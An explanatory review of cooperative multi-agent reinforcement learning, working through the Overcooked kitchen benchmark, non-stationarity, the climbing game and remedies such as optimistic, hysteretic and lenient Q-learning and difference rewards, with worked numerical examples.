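# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for cooperation and division of labour: what is known and what is open when learners share knowledge

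## The learning problem and its basic terms

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent can be a robot, a character in a video game or a language model that handles part of a job. It only needs to receive information and choose actions. In the cooperative branch, every agent works for the same score. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) mentions warehouse robots, logistics and aerial delivery among the uses. The subject is older than the current wave of AI, and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Panait and Luke, 2003) already surveyed a large literature. Most of the algorithms extend single-agent algorithms, so this section starts with one agent in a kitchen and adds a second later.

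### The kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test how well trained agents work with people. The test became popular, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports results on the original five kitchen layouts.

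Two cooks move around a small grid with counters, pots, and dispensers that supply unlimited onions and dishes. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20. At every step, each cook picks one of six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the tile in front of the cook, and it can be used to pick up an onion or drop it in a pot, for example. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents by total reward over 400 steps.

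### One cook

In a kitchen with one cook, the state describes where the cook stands, what the cook holds, and how many onions are in each pot. At every step, the cook picks an action, the kitchen moves to a new state, and the cook receives a reward, which is nearly always zero. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) write this as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S and A are the sets of states and actions, P gives the probability of each next state, R gives the reward, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

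A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, and the cook aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. Two kinds of value help the cook find one. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the cook first takes action a there and then follows the policy.

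Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of Q for the best policy and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose every entry starts at zero, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The first time the cook serves a soup, the entry for "interact" at the serving area rises from 0 to 2. The next time the cook takes the step that leads there, the entry for that step rises to about 0.2, although the step earned no reward. Over many episodes, the entries for earlier steps rise in the same way, back to the first onion. With finitely many states and actions, enough exploration and a suitably shrinking learning rate, the table converges to the correct values. Large problems need a neural network in place of the table, and this guarantee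 does not apply to the network.

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy, usually a neural network with parameters θ. After each batch of episodes, they shift θ to make actions with high returns more probable. The shift follows the average of Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s) over the states and actions that the policy visits. Raw returns are noisy, so most current methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate values. The policy network (the actor) then learns from the advantage, A = Q − V, which measures how much better an action was than the policy's average in that state.

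PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, discourages large policy changes in a single update, because one lucky batch of episodes could otherwise change a decent policy far too much. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where "clip" keeps ρ within that range. If ε is 0.2 and an action that went well had a probability of 10%, raising its probability above 12% brings no further gain.

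### Two cooks, one reward

With a second cook the standard model becomes the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato defines it by nine items, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the set of agents, here the two cooks.
- S is the set of states, with a probability distribution for the first one.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action **a**.
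- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the team reward, one number for the joint action.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- O is the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the new state.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- γ is the discount factor, as before.

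The model is cooperative because all agents share one reward function, R. It is decentralised because agent i sees only its own observations, not the state, so its policy πᵢ has to map its past observations and actions to its next action. A solution is one such policy for each agent.

Those histories make the problem very large. Suppose each cook could see only whether the soup is ready at each of four steps. That gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible histories. With six actions available at each, a cook has 6¹⁵ deterministic policies, about 470 billion, and the pair has the square of that, about 2 × 10²³. Finding an optimal solution over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, which means roughly that the worst-case computation grows doubly exponentially. For a single agent that sees the full state, it grows only polynomially. In any realistic task, the practical aim is therefore a team that performs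 well rather than optimally.

The original Overcooked is an easier case because both cooks see the whole kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) restricts each cook's view and hides some information. In one of its new kitchens, which *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses as a test, only one cook sees the recipe. The other has to work out the dish from the ingredients its partner carries.

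### Three ways to train the team

The most direct approach is to treat the team as a single agent. One learner takes in everything that both cooks see and picks both actions at once, so any single-agent algorithm will work. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of cooks. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint actions, three have 216, and ten have more than 60 million. The number of states also multiplies. In Panait and Luke's example, two agents with 100 states each form a team with as many as 10,000. The learner can reduce the number of options by choosing the second cook's action after the first's, which leaves 6 + 6 = 12 to consider. But each choice then depends on the earlier ones, and the cooks need a central controller, or a fast channel between them, the whole time they are cooking.

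At the other extreme, each cook runs its own Q-learning or PPO on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other cook as part of the kitchen. Claus and Boutilier named such agents "independent learners" in 1998. With ten cooks, there are ten learners with six actions each. As Amato explains, a cook's Q-value is an average over whatever its partner did during training. A value of 15 for waiting by the pot therefore means that waiting was worth 15 given how the partner behaved in recent episodes.

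Centralised training with decentralised execution lies between these two and is the most common approach. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including both cooks' observations, the joint action and the hidden state. After training, each cook acts only on its own history. Often each cook has its own actor, and a single critic that takes the whole team's information as input helps train all the actors. The critic is not needed after training. Another family of methods, value factorisation, builds a team value from per-agent values so that each agent can choose its action alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls centralised training with decentralised execution a design principle rather than a single algorithm, and Amato knows of no formal definition, so two methods under this heading can have very little in common.

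### Four difficulties in one kitchen

Suppose cook A learns to stand by the pot with a dish because cook B reliably brings the onions. If B, who is also learning, gradually switches to fetching dishes, A's habit becomes useless even though the kitchen hasn't changed. Panait and Luke describe this as moving the goalposts, and the technical name is non-stationarity. The convergence result for Q-learning assumes a fixed environment, so it doesn't apply here.

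A separate problem is working out who earned the reward. When a soup is delivered, the cook who carried three onions gets 20, and so does a cook who did nothing useful. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* that agents cannot tell from a single number whose action earned it. Working that out is called credit assignment, and giving every agent the same signal without trying to do so is called flat credit. Delay makes credit assignment harder, because at least 20 steps pass between the last onion and the reward. To reduce this difficulty, Carroll and colleagues added small rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and picking up the soup, then faded them to zero over the course of training. Designing such rewards requires already knowing the steps for making soup. They also saw something close to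 free-riding in one starting position of the kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, where training went poorly and an agent that had learned alongside a model of human play left most of the hard work to that model.

The cooks must also decide how to split the work. In the kitchen called Cramped Room, either cook can do every job, and the main risk is a collision. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone, so the two must divide the labour or score nothing. Most kitchens are less clear-cut, and the cooks can waste effort. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) gives the example of both cooks fetching a dish when only one soup is cooking. A cook's role is the part of the work it regularly does. Several arrangements may be equally good, but the cooks still have to settle on the same one. In Coordination Ring, a kitchen with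 a circular path, they do well if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, and collide otherwise.

Finally, one cook's experience may or may not be useful to the other. In Cramped Room, a record of A filling a pot can teach B to do the same. But if A can reach only the dispensers and B only the pots, A's record contains no example of B's job. The jobs differ even more in *NestRL* (2026), which has six recipes in three types that share no ingredients, and partners who can each prepare only the two recipes of their own type. A record of making lettuce and onion would teach a tomato-and-carrot cook little beyond how to get around the kitchen. Borrowed knowledge can also do harm, which is called negative transfer. Even without borrowing, a habit learned with one partner can work badly with another, as Carroll and colleagues found in Asymmetric Advantages. Agents that had trained with copies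 of themselves used only the top pot, and when paired with people, who use both, they waited at the top pot while the human filled the other.

### What agents can share

Researchers use the word "sharing" for at least six things, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the next.

- Agents can share observations, as when each cook reports what it sees at every step. If reporting is instant, free and noiseless, sharing everything is optimal, and the problem turns back into the one with a single learner.
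- They can share recorded experience: B learns from stored records of what A observed, did and received.
- They can share network parameters, with one neural network serving as the policy of several agents and learning from the data of all of them. The cooks can still behave differently, because their histories differ and because designers often add an input that identifies the cook.
- A learned skill, such as "fetch an onion and put it in the nearest pot", can pass from one agent to another as a finished routine.
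- Advice is a suggestion from one agent about what another should do in its present situation.
- Messages are signals that agents send while they work. The agents may have to learn what the signals mean, and sending them may have a cost.

Parameter sharing is the easiest of these to overlook. As Amato notes, standard implementations of "independent" PPO train one network for the whole team, so their agents are not strictly independent learners.

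### Kinds of evidence

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately in the kitchen called Counter Circuit, each with a copy of itself. The average score was 163 with the training partner and 59 with the other agents. They then repeated the training, still with copies only, but started the episodes from situations that arise when different agents meet, and the averages rose to 184 and 140 respectively. Much of the original drop with other agents had therefore come from unfamiliar situations, though it could easily be misread as a failure to coordinate. Carroll and colleagues had raised a similar explanation for their own results with human partners, but thought it unlikely.

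How far a claim can be trusted depends on the kind of evidence behind it. A proof holds under its assumptions, which real tasks rarely meet. Controlled experiments with small learners can isolate a cause, but the effect may disappear in a larger task. Benchmark comparisons show which methods perform better but not why, and an audit like the one in Counter Circuit can show that an explanation is wrong without supplying a better method. Controlled training of small language-model teams is closer to the systems now in use, but it is expensive, so the number of runs is low. Records of large training runs show what is possible at scale, but they seldom include a second run with one ingredient removed, so the cause of a success is usually uncertain.

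## Proofs and small games about agents that learn at the same time

An independent learner treats its teammates as part of the environment. Two lines of mathematics show why the standard convergence proofs no longer apply once the teammates learn too. Learning still converges in many of these cases, but it can converge to a poor result, as a game with only nine outcomes shows.

### The environment as one agent sees it

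Take the true transition function T and team reward R of the Dec-POMDP, and assume for now that every agent sees the full state. Let π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) be the probability that agent i's teammates choose the combination of actions a₋ᵢ in state s. Agent i controls only its own action aᵢ, so it experiences an average over everything its teammates might do:

Tᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) T(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), s′)

Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) R(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

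Both sums run over a₋ᵢ and contain π₋ᵢ. While the teammates' policies stay fixed, so do Tᵢ and Rᵢ, and agent i has an ordinary Markov decision process. When a teammate updates its policy, Tᵢ and Rᵢ change too, unless the teammate's actions make no difference to agent i. Gronauer and Diepold (2021), in *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning*, define non-stationarity as this change in the transition function, and Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also include changes in the reward function.

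Suppose that a cook who waits by the pot with a dish earns a reward of 10 if the partner brings the onions and 0 otherwise. If the partner brings them with probability h, the expected reward for waiting is 10h, which is 2 when h is 0.2 and 9 when h is 0.9. If some other job always gives 5, the cook's best choice changes when h passes 0.5, even though T and R stay the same. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, similarly note that an agent's expected return can change after another agent's update even if its own policy stays fixed.

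When each agent sees only part of the environment, a teammate's action depends on what that teammate has seen, so the average must also run over the teammates' possible histories. The result still depends on the teammates' policies, π₋ᵢ.

### Which proofs this breaks

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a fixed environment, an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often, and learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. When teammates change their behaviour, the environment isn't fixed, and the shrinking learning rates then do harm.

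Suppose the cook has waited by the pot 100 times while h was 0.2, and uses a learning rate that makes Q the average of past rewards, so Q is about 2. Then the partner improves and h jumps to 0.9. The cook needs another 75 tries before the average rises above 5, the value of the other job. Since waiting looks like the worse option, the cook tries it only when exploring. If that happens in one round out of twenty, 75 tries take about 1,500 rounds, and by then the partner has probably changed again. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, six tries would be enough on average, but the estimate would never settle, because every reward of 10 or 0 shifts it.

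The proofs for SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and for methods that estimate V under a given policy also assume a fixed environment. The policy-gradient formula still gives agent i the right direction when it is calculated, but the teammates' next update changes the function the agent is trying to maximize. Such updates also make stored experience out of date. A single learner that controls the whole team keeps all its guarantees because T and R over joint actions do not change.

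*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts algorithms by how they deal with changing partners: they ignore the change, forget old data, prepare for particular types of partner, learn a model of the partner, or model the partner as someone who is modelling them. Independent Q-learning ignores the change, and it often works even though its proof no longer holds. Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate the danger with rock-paper-scissors, where each player keeps adapting to the other's latest habit and neither settles on a strategy. Those players are opponents, but when agents share a reward, whatever improves it for one improves it for all, and some of the lost theory can be rebuilt on that fact.

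### Computing the best team policy

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, left learning out of the problem altogether. Their question was this: given a full description of a Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon, is there a joint policy with an expected return of at least K? This is the NEXP-complete problem from the previous section, and they proved that it is that hard even for two agents. Complexity theorists have proved that NEXP contains problems with no polynomial-time solution, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. This is firmer than the usual NP-hardness result, which depends on the unproved conjecture that P and NP differ. (The doubly exponential growth does rest on a conjecture, that EXP and NEXP differ.)

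The difficulty comes from the agents' separate views. A single agent with a partial view can summarise its past as a probability for each state, and its finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, which is hard but probably easier than the team's problem. An agent in a team also has to account for what its teammates may have seen and how they will act on it.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't rule out fast algorithms for particular kinds of task, and many real tasks have structure that helps. If every agent sees the full state, for example, the separate histories no longer matter, and the computation is polynomial in the number of states and joint actions. It also doesn't rule out finding a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change improves. However, Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that getting within a fixed margin of the best return is also NEXP-hard.

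None of this explains the failures in the small games below. Anyone can find the best outcome there by reading nine numbers.

### Small steps on a shared return

In a Markov potential game, a single function Φ of the joint policy tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy and the others don't, the change in that agent's own return equals the change in Φ:

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

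Zhang and colleagues note that games with a shared reward are a special case in which Φ is the team's return. Each agent's gradient is then one part of the gradient of that return. If all the agents take small steps at once, each using only its own part, the team as a whole does ordinary gradient ascent.

The steps have to be small. In a stripped-down version of Coordination Ring, two cooks get 10 if they walk in the same direction and 0 if they collide. Cook A goes clockwise with probability 0.9 and cook B with probability 0.2, so the expected reward is 10 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 2.6. If both switch fully to their best reply, A goes anticlockwise because B usually does, B goes clockwise because A usually does, and they collide. They then swap directions every round and keep colliding. The gradient of the expected reward is −6 for A's probability and +8 for B's. A step of 0.01 times the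 gradient changes the probabilities to 0.84 and 0.28 and raises the expected reward to 3.5. More steps like this end with both cooks going clockwise.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved that if every agent runs gradient ascent independently, the team reaches a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy alone. The number of steps needed is proportional to 1/ε² and grows with the size of the team, but not with the number of joint actions, which is the appeal of independent learning. When the agents estimate their gradients from samples, the bound rises to order 1/ε⁶.

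The theorem's assumptions are demanding. It requires finitely many states and actions, and every agent must see the full state. Each policy must be a table of probabilities. The starting states must cover the whole state space, and every agent must run the algorithm with a suitably small step size. So the theorem doesn't cover Dec-POMDPs, where agents see only part of the state, or the neural-network policies that people train in practice.

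It also guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. When the reward is shared, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, but there can be others. In the ring, two cooks who each flip a fair coin are in equilibrium. Their expected reward is 5, and neither can raise it alone, because both directions are equally good against a coin flip.

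### Taking turns

The two cooks who kept swapping could also have solved their problem by changing their policies one at a time. If A first switches to anticlockwise, the expected reward rises from 2.6 to 8. B then does best by going anticlockwise too, which raises the reward to 10.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built this into an algorithm for neural networks. They start from an identity about the advantage. Let Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ) be the expected return when agents 1 to m have picked their actions and the others follow their current policies. Agent m's advantage is the difference its action makes after the earlier agents have chosen:

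Aₘ = Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ) − Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

When we add up the agents' advantages, every term cancels except the first and last, leaving Q(s, **a**) − V(s), the advantage of the joint action. This result is called the multi-agent advantage decomposition. In the ring with the original probabilities, V is 2.6. If A goes clockwise, the expected reward is 2, so A's advantage is −0.6. If B then also goes clockwise, the reward is 10, so B's advantage is 8. The two advantages add up to 7.4, which equals 10 − 2.6.

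It follows that the team improves if each agent in turn makes a change with a positive expected advantage, given the changes already made. The new policies also lead the agents to different states, so each agent is penalised for moving far from its old policy. Kuba and colleagues proved that with exact advantages and a large enough penalty, the return never falls from one round of updates to the next. If the agents also update in a random order, with every order possible, the limits of the process are Nash equilibria. The proof assumes a shared reward, a state that every agent sees, and a small minimum probability for every action.

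Two practical algorithms approximate this procedure. HATRPO replaces the penalty with a limit on how far each policy may move. HAPPO uses PPO's clipping, so agent m maximises the smaller of ρM and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)M, where M is the joint advantage multiplied by the probability ratios of the agents that have already updated in this round. Multiplying by these ratios lets later agents account for the earlier changes. Both algorithms estimate advantages from a limited batch of episodes, so the theorem explains their design but does not strictly apply to them.

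Lin and colleagues also update one agent while its partners' policies stay fixed, but they write each policy as a program. A language model reads the other agents' code and revises one agent's code in response. In their experiments, this solved several coordination games and a grid-world task in which agents gather food together. Keeping the other agents' code fixed removes the non-stationarity during each revision, but it doesn't by itself prevent the team from settling on a poor equilibrium. That can happen even when each agent plays a best response to the others at every turn.

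### The climbing game

The standard example comes from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). One agent picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell. They play repeatedly, and neither knows the table in advance.

| | Column a | Column b | Column c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
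| **Row b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At first, both agents explore by picking actions at random. For the row agent, action a has an average payoff of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33, b has −5.67 and c has 1.67. For the column agent, the averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Action c looks best to both agents, so they drift towards the cell with a payoff of 5.

That cell isn't an equilibrium. With the column agent on c, the row agent's three actions yield 0, 6 and 5, so the row agent moves to b. The column agent's actions now yield −30, 7 and 6, so it moves to b as well, and they receive 7. The process stops there because the row agent's alternatives yield −30 and 0, and the column agent's yield −30 and 6. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed exactly this sequence.

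The agents can get from 7 to 11 only if both switch to a, and whoever switches first gets −30. If the column agent mixes a and b, a is the row agent's best action only when the column agent plays a in more than 73% of rounds, which is far more often than a little random exploration would produce.

The path also shows the limits of the turn-taking theorem. If the agents take turns moving to their best replies, starting with the row agent, the expected reward rises with every move, as it should, from −3.44 under random play to 1.67, then 5, 6 and 7. The team still ends up 4 below the reward in the best cell.

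Claus and Boutilier gave a convergence theorem for this kind of repeated game, with a fairly informal argument that the probability of independent Q-learners playing an equilibrium tends to 1. The theorem requires the learning rate to shrink as in the single-agent proof, the agents to keep trying every action, and exploration to fade over time. Fading exploration makes it unlikely that both agents explore at once, so each can find its best reply to a partner whose behaviour is nearly fixed. But it also slows learning, because each move towards equilibrium needs fresh evidence and the agents gather less and less of it. Claus and Boutilier thought the guarantee might have limited practical value in complicated games.

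They also tested joint-action learners, which can see each other's actions. Such a learner estimates all nine cells of the table, counts how often its partner plays each action, and uses those counts to value its own actions. This helped surprisingly little. Even when a joint-action learner knows that the table contains an 11, it weights the 11 by how often its partner plays a, which is almost never. In a small experiment on a related game, adding a bonus for the best reward that an action could lead to did help. Independent learners don't have the joint table, so they need another way to favour actions that could lead to high rewards.

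### Relative overgeneralisation

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this kind of failure relative overgeneralisation. Agents prefer a worse equilibrium to the best one because their actions in the worse one do better against an arbitrary partner. In the climbing game, c has the highest average payoff, and best replies lead from there to the equilibrium at 7. Large penalties make the problem worse but aren't necessary. In one of Wei and Luke's examples, the payoff rows are 10, 0, 0; then 0, 5, 6; then 0, 6, 7. The row averages are 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, so both agents tend towards the last action and get 7 instead of 10.

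Wei and Luke note that the problem requires at least three actions per agent, and suggest that this is why researchers who tested on very small games rarely came across it. Suppose instead that two agents have two actions each and that each agent's partner chooses at random. The best cell pays M, the cell diagonally opposite pays N, and the other two pay x and y. Up to a factor of two, the row agent's average payoff for its action in the best cell, minus its average for the other action, is M + x − y − N. The same difference for the column agent is M + y − x − N. The two differences sum to 2(M − N), which is positive, so at least one agent is drawn towards its part of the best cell.

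*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) uses a related term, shadowed equilibrium. An equilibrium is shadowed by another joint policy if the team's lowest possible payoff when one agent deviates from the equilibrium is below its lowest possible payoff when one agent deviates from the other policy. In the climbing game, c–c shadows the equilibrium with payoff 11, because one agent's deviation can reduce the team's payoff to −30 from that equilibrium but only to 0 from c–c. Gronauer and Diepold treat relative overgeneralisation as one form of shadowed equilibrium.

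### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners

The averages mislead because they include all the rounds in which the partner was exploring or hadn't yet learned its part. One remedy is to ignore those rounds. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) introduced in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, an estimate can only go up:

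Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max { Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, u) }

The inner maximum is taken over agent i's next actions u, and the estimates start at or below the lowest possible value. In the climbing game, the row agent's estimates become 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c. Action b also yielded 6 and −30, but the rule discarded both because 7 is higher. The column agent's estimates become 11, 7 and 6, so both agents choose a.

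The optimistic estimate also removes the non-stationarity, because it is a maximum over the teammates' actions, whereas an ordinary learner's estimate is an average weighted by π₋ᵢ. The maximum doesn't depend on how often teammates choose each action, provided they try each one now and then. The cook from the first example would value waiting by the pot at 10 whether h was 0.2 or 0.9.

A second rule deals with ties. If two cells give a reward of 10, as in the ring, both directions eventually have an estimate of 10, and the cooks could still choose different ones. So an agent changes its policy only when its current action no longer has the highest estimate. The first time the cooks happen to walk the same way, both receive 10 and adopt that direction. They keep it even if the other direction later yields 10, because that is no improvement. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that agents following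 these two rules find an optimal joint policy in any cooperative Markov game with deterministic rewards and transitions.

This fails when rewards are random. In a common variant of the climbing game, the b–b cell gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is still 7. But an optimistic learner records 14 the first time it receives that reward and never lowers the estimate, so b looks better than a, which never gives more than 11. The agent can't tell whether a low reward came from a partner's mistake, which it should ignore, or from the game itself, which it should take into account. Random transitions cause the same error, because the learner keeps the value from the luckiest next state.

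Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* with teams of robots in mind. Write d for r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, u). The agent uses one learning rate for good news and a smaller one for bad news:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + αd, if d ≥ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← (1 − β) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + βd, otherwise, with β < α

If β equals α, this is ordinary Q-learning, and if β is zero, estimates never fall. A good value in between is hard to choose. An estimate settles roughly where the upward and downward corrections balance. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.01, the row agent facing a random partner in the original climbing game values a at about 6.7, b at 4.8 and c at 4.2, so it prefers a despite the −30. But with the same rates, the estimate for a cell that pays 14 or 0 settles near 12.7, which is more than 11. Raising β to 0.05 lowers that estimate to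 9.3, but against a random partner a then settles near −1.6 and c at 2.5, so the agent again prefers c to a because of the −30.

Lenient learning changes the degree of optimism over time. The idea is that low rewards early on are mostly the fault of partners who don't know what they are doing yet, and low rewards later are probably real. In Wei and Luke's version, called LMRL2, every action has a temperature τ(a) that starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% each time the agent chooses the action. In a repeated game with one state, the update is

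Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + αr

and the agent always applies it if r is at least Q(a). If r is lower, it applies the update only with probability 1 − e^(−1/(θτ(a))), and otherwise leaves Q(a) alone. The parameter θ sets how long the lenience lasts. At θ = 1, the agent takes in about 2% of low rewards at the start and about 86% after it has chosen the action 920 times. In games with several states, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) takes the place of r. Some of the next state's temperature also flows back to the current one, so that early states don't cool down before news of later rewards has reached them.

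### How well the remedies work

Matignon and colleagues compared several of these methods over 500 trials per game, tuning the exploration for each. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended on the best joint action, and a dash means they didn't run the test. The penalty game pays 10 for a–a or c–c, −100 if one agent plays a and the other c, 2 for b–b, and 0 otherwise.

| | Penalty game | Climbing game | Climbing, b–b random | Climbing, all cells random |
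|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97 | 16 | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 7 | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

Recursive FMQ records the average and maximum reward for each action and gives more weight to the maximum if it occurs often. It works only for repeated games with a single state.

The 97% for ordinary Q-learning depends heavily on tuning. Exploration in that game was controlled by a temperature that was multiplied by a constant factor every round. With a factor of 0.997 the agents found a best cell in 96.6% of trials, with 0.99 in 61.7%, and with 0.9 in none. A user who doesn't know the answer beforehand has no obvious way to pick the right factor.

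Lenient learning has a milder form of the same problem. Wei and Luke tuned every method separately for each of twelve games, and LMRL2 was in the top group more often than any other. But the best value of θ was 10 million for the ordinary climbing game, 1,000 with one random cell and 10 with all cells random. At 10 million, the agent ignores over 99% of low rewards until it has chosen an action about 3,000 times, so it is practically an optimistic learner. At 10, that phase ends after about 320 choices. Tuning θ for each game in effect gave LMRL2 information about how random the rewards were. LMRL2 had the most successes in the fully random game, though Wei and Luke knew of no algorithm that solved it completely.

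Coordination is harder to learn in larger teams, partly because at least one agent is more likely to be exploring in any given round. If ten agents each explore independently in 10% of rounds, at least one explores in 65% of rounds. In a version of the penalty game for several agents, with random rewards for the safe choice, ordinary Q-learning succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents and 6% with four. Hysteretic learning fell from 98% to 14%, and distributed Q-learning failed in every trial, even with two agents.

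Games with several states give similar results. In a small game with a heavy penalty for failing to coordinate, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning always found the best outcome when rewards were deterministic, while ordinary Q-learning found it in 6% of trials. When the reward for the safe option was random, distributed Q-learning found the best outcome in 0% of trials, hysteretic in 39% and ordinary in 12%. In a harder pursuit task, where two predators have to catch a prey that moves at random, hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps and distributed learners about 25. Ordinary learners made the fewest captures but also incurred the fewest penalties, 2,325 compared with 6,109 for distributed learners, which are designed to ignore penalties.

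All three remedies assume that the partner will eventually play its part, which is reasonable if the partner is running the same algorithm. If it isn't, an optimistic cook may wait by the pot for onions that arrive one time in five. Wei and Luke cite 2006 experiments by Sullivan and colleagues in which lenient learners easily found the best equilibrium with copies of themselves but had trouble finding it with partners that used a different learning method.

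## Ways to compute each agent's share of a team result

Optimistic and lenient learners cope with a teammate's mistakes by ignoring some low rewards, but they still learn from a reward that depends on everyone's actions. Other methods estimate each agent's contribution and train the agent on that estimate.

### How noisy a team reward is

Suppose eight agents each add an independent amount with variance σ² to the team reward. The total has variance 8σ², and each agent's part accounts for an eighth of it. To learn which of two actions is better, an agent has to average out the other seven parts, so it needs about eight times as many episodes as it would if it could observe its own part. With 100 agents, it needs about 100 times as many.

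Policy gradients have the same problem. When agent i updates its policy with Q(s, **a**) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ|s), the value Q(s, **a**) changes with the teammates' actions even if agent i does the same thing every time. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared this update with one that uses agent i's own value, which is the average of Q over the teammates' actions. Both updates point in the same direction on average. The variance of the first exceeds that of the second by at most

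(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

Here n is the number of agents, ε is the largest advantage any single agent's action can have while the others' actions stay fixed, and B is the largest size of ∇ log πᵢ. The bound grows linearly with n.

The theorem assumes that every critic is exact, but a real agent has to learn its own value from returns that contain all its teammates' noise, so the theorem doesn't mean that agents should simply use their own values. MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic, also has noisy updates, which *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to the use of one joint advantage for every agent.

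### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares what the team received with what it would have received if agent i had taken some default action cᵢ, such as doing nothing:

Dᵢ = R(s, **a**) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

If the team reward is a sum of eight separate parts and agent i affects only one, the other seven cancel. In a one-step task, changing agent i's action changes Dᵢ and the team reward by the same amount, because the second term doesn't depend on that action. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, called their version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him.

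They tested difference rewards on 168 agents that each choose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors earns the team x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors. The team earns the most when six agents visit on each of six nights and the other 132 all visit on the seventh. In a typical run, after 2,000 weeks, the team earned about 13.1 a week with difference rewards, 6.0 when every agent received the team reward, and 3.3 when the visitors on each night split that night's total equally.

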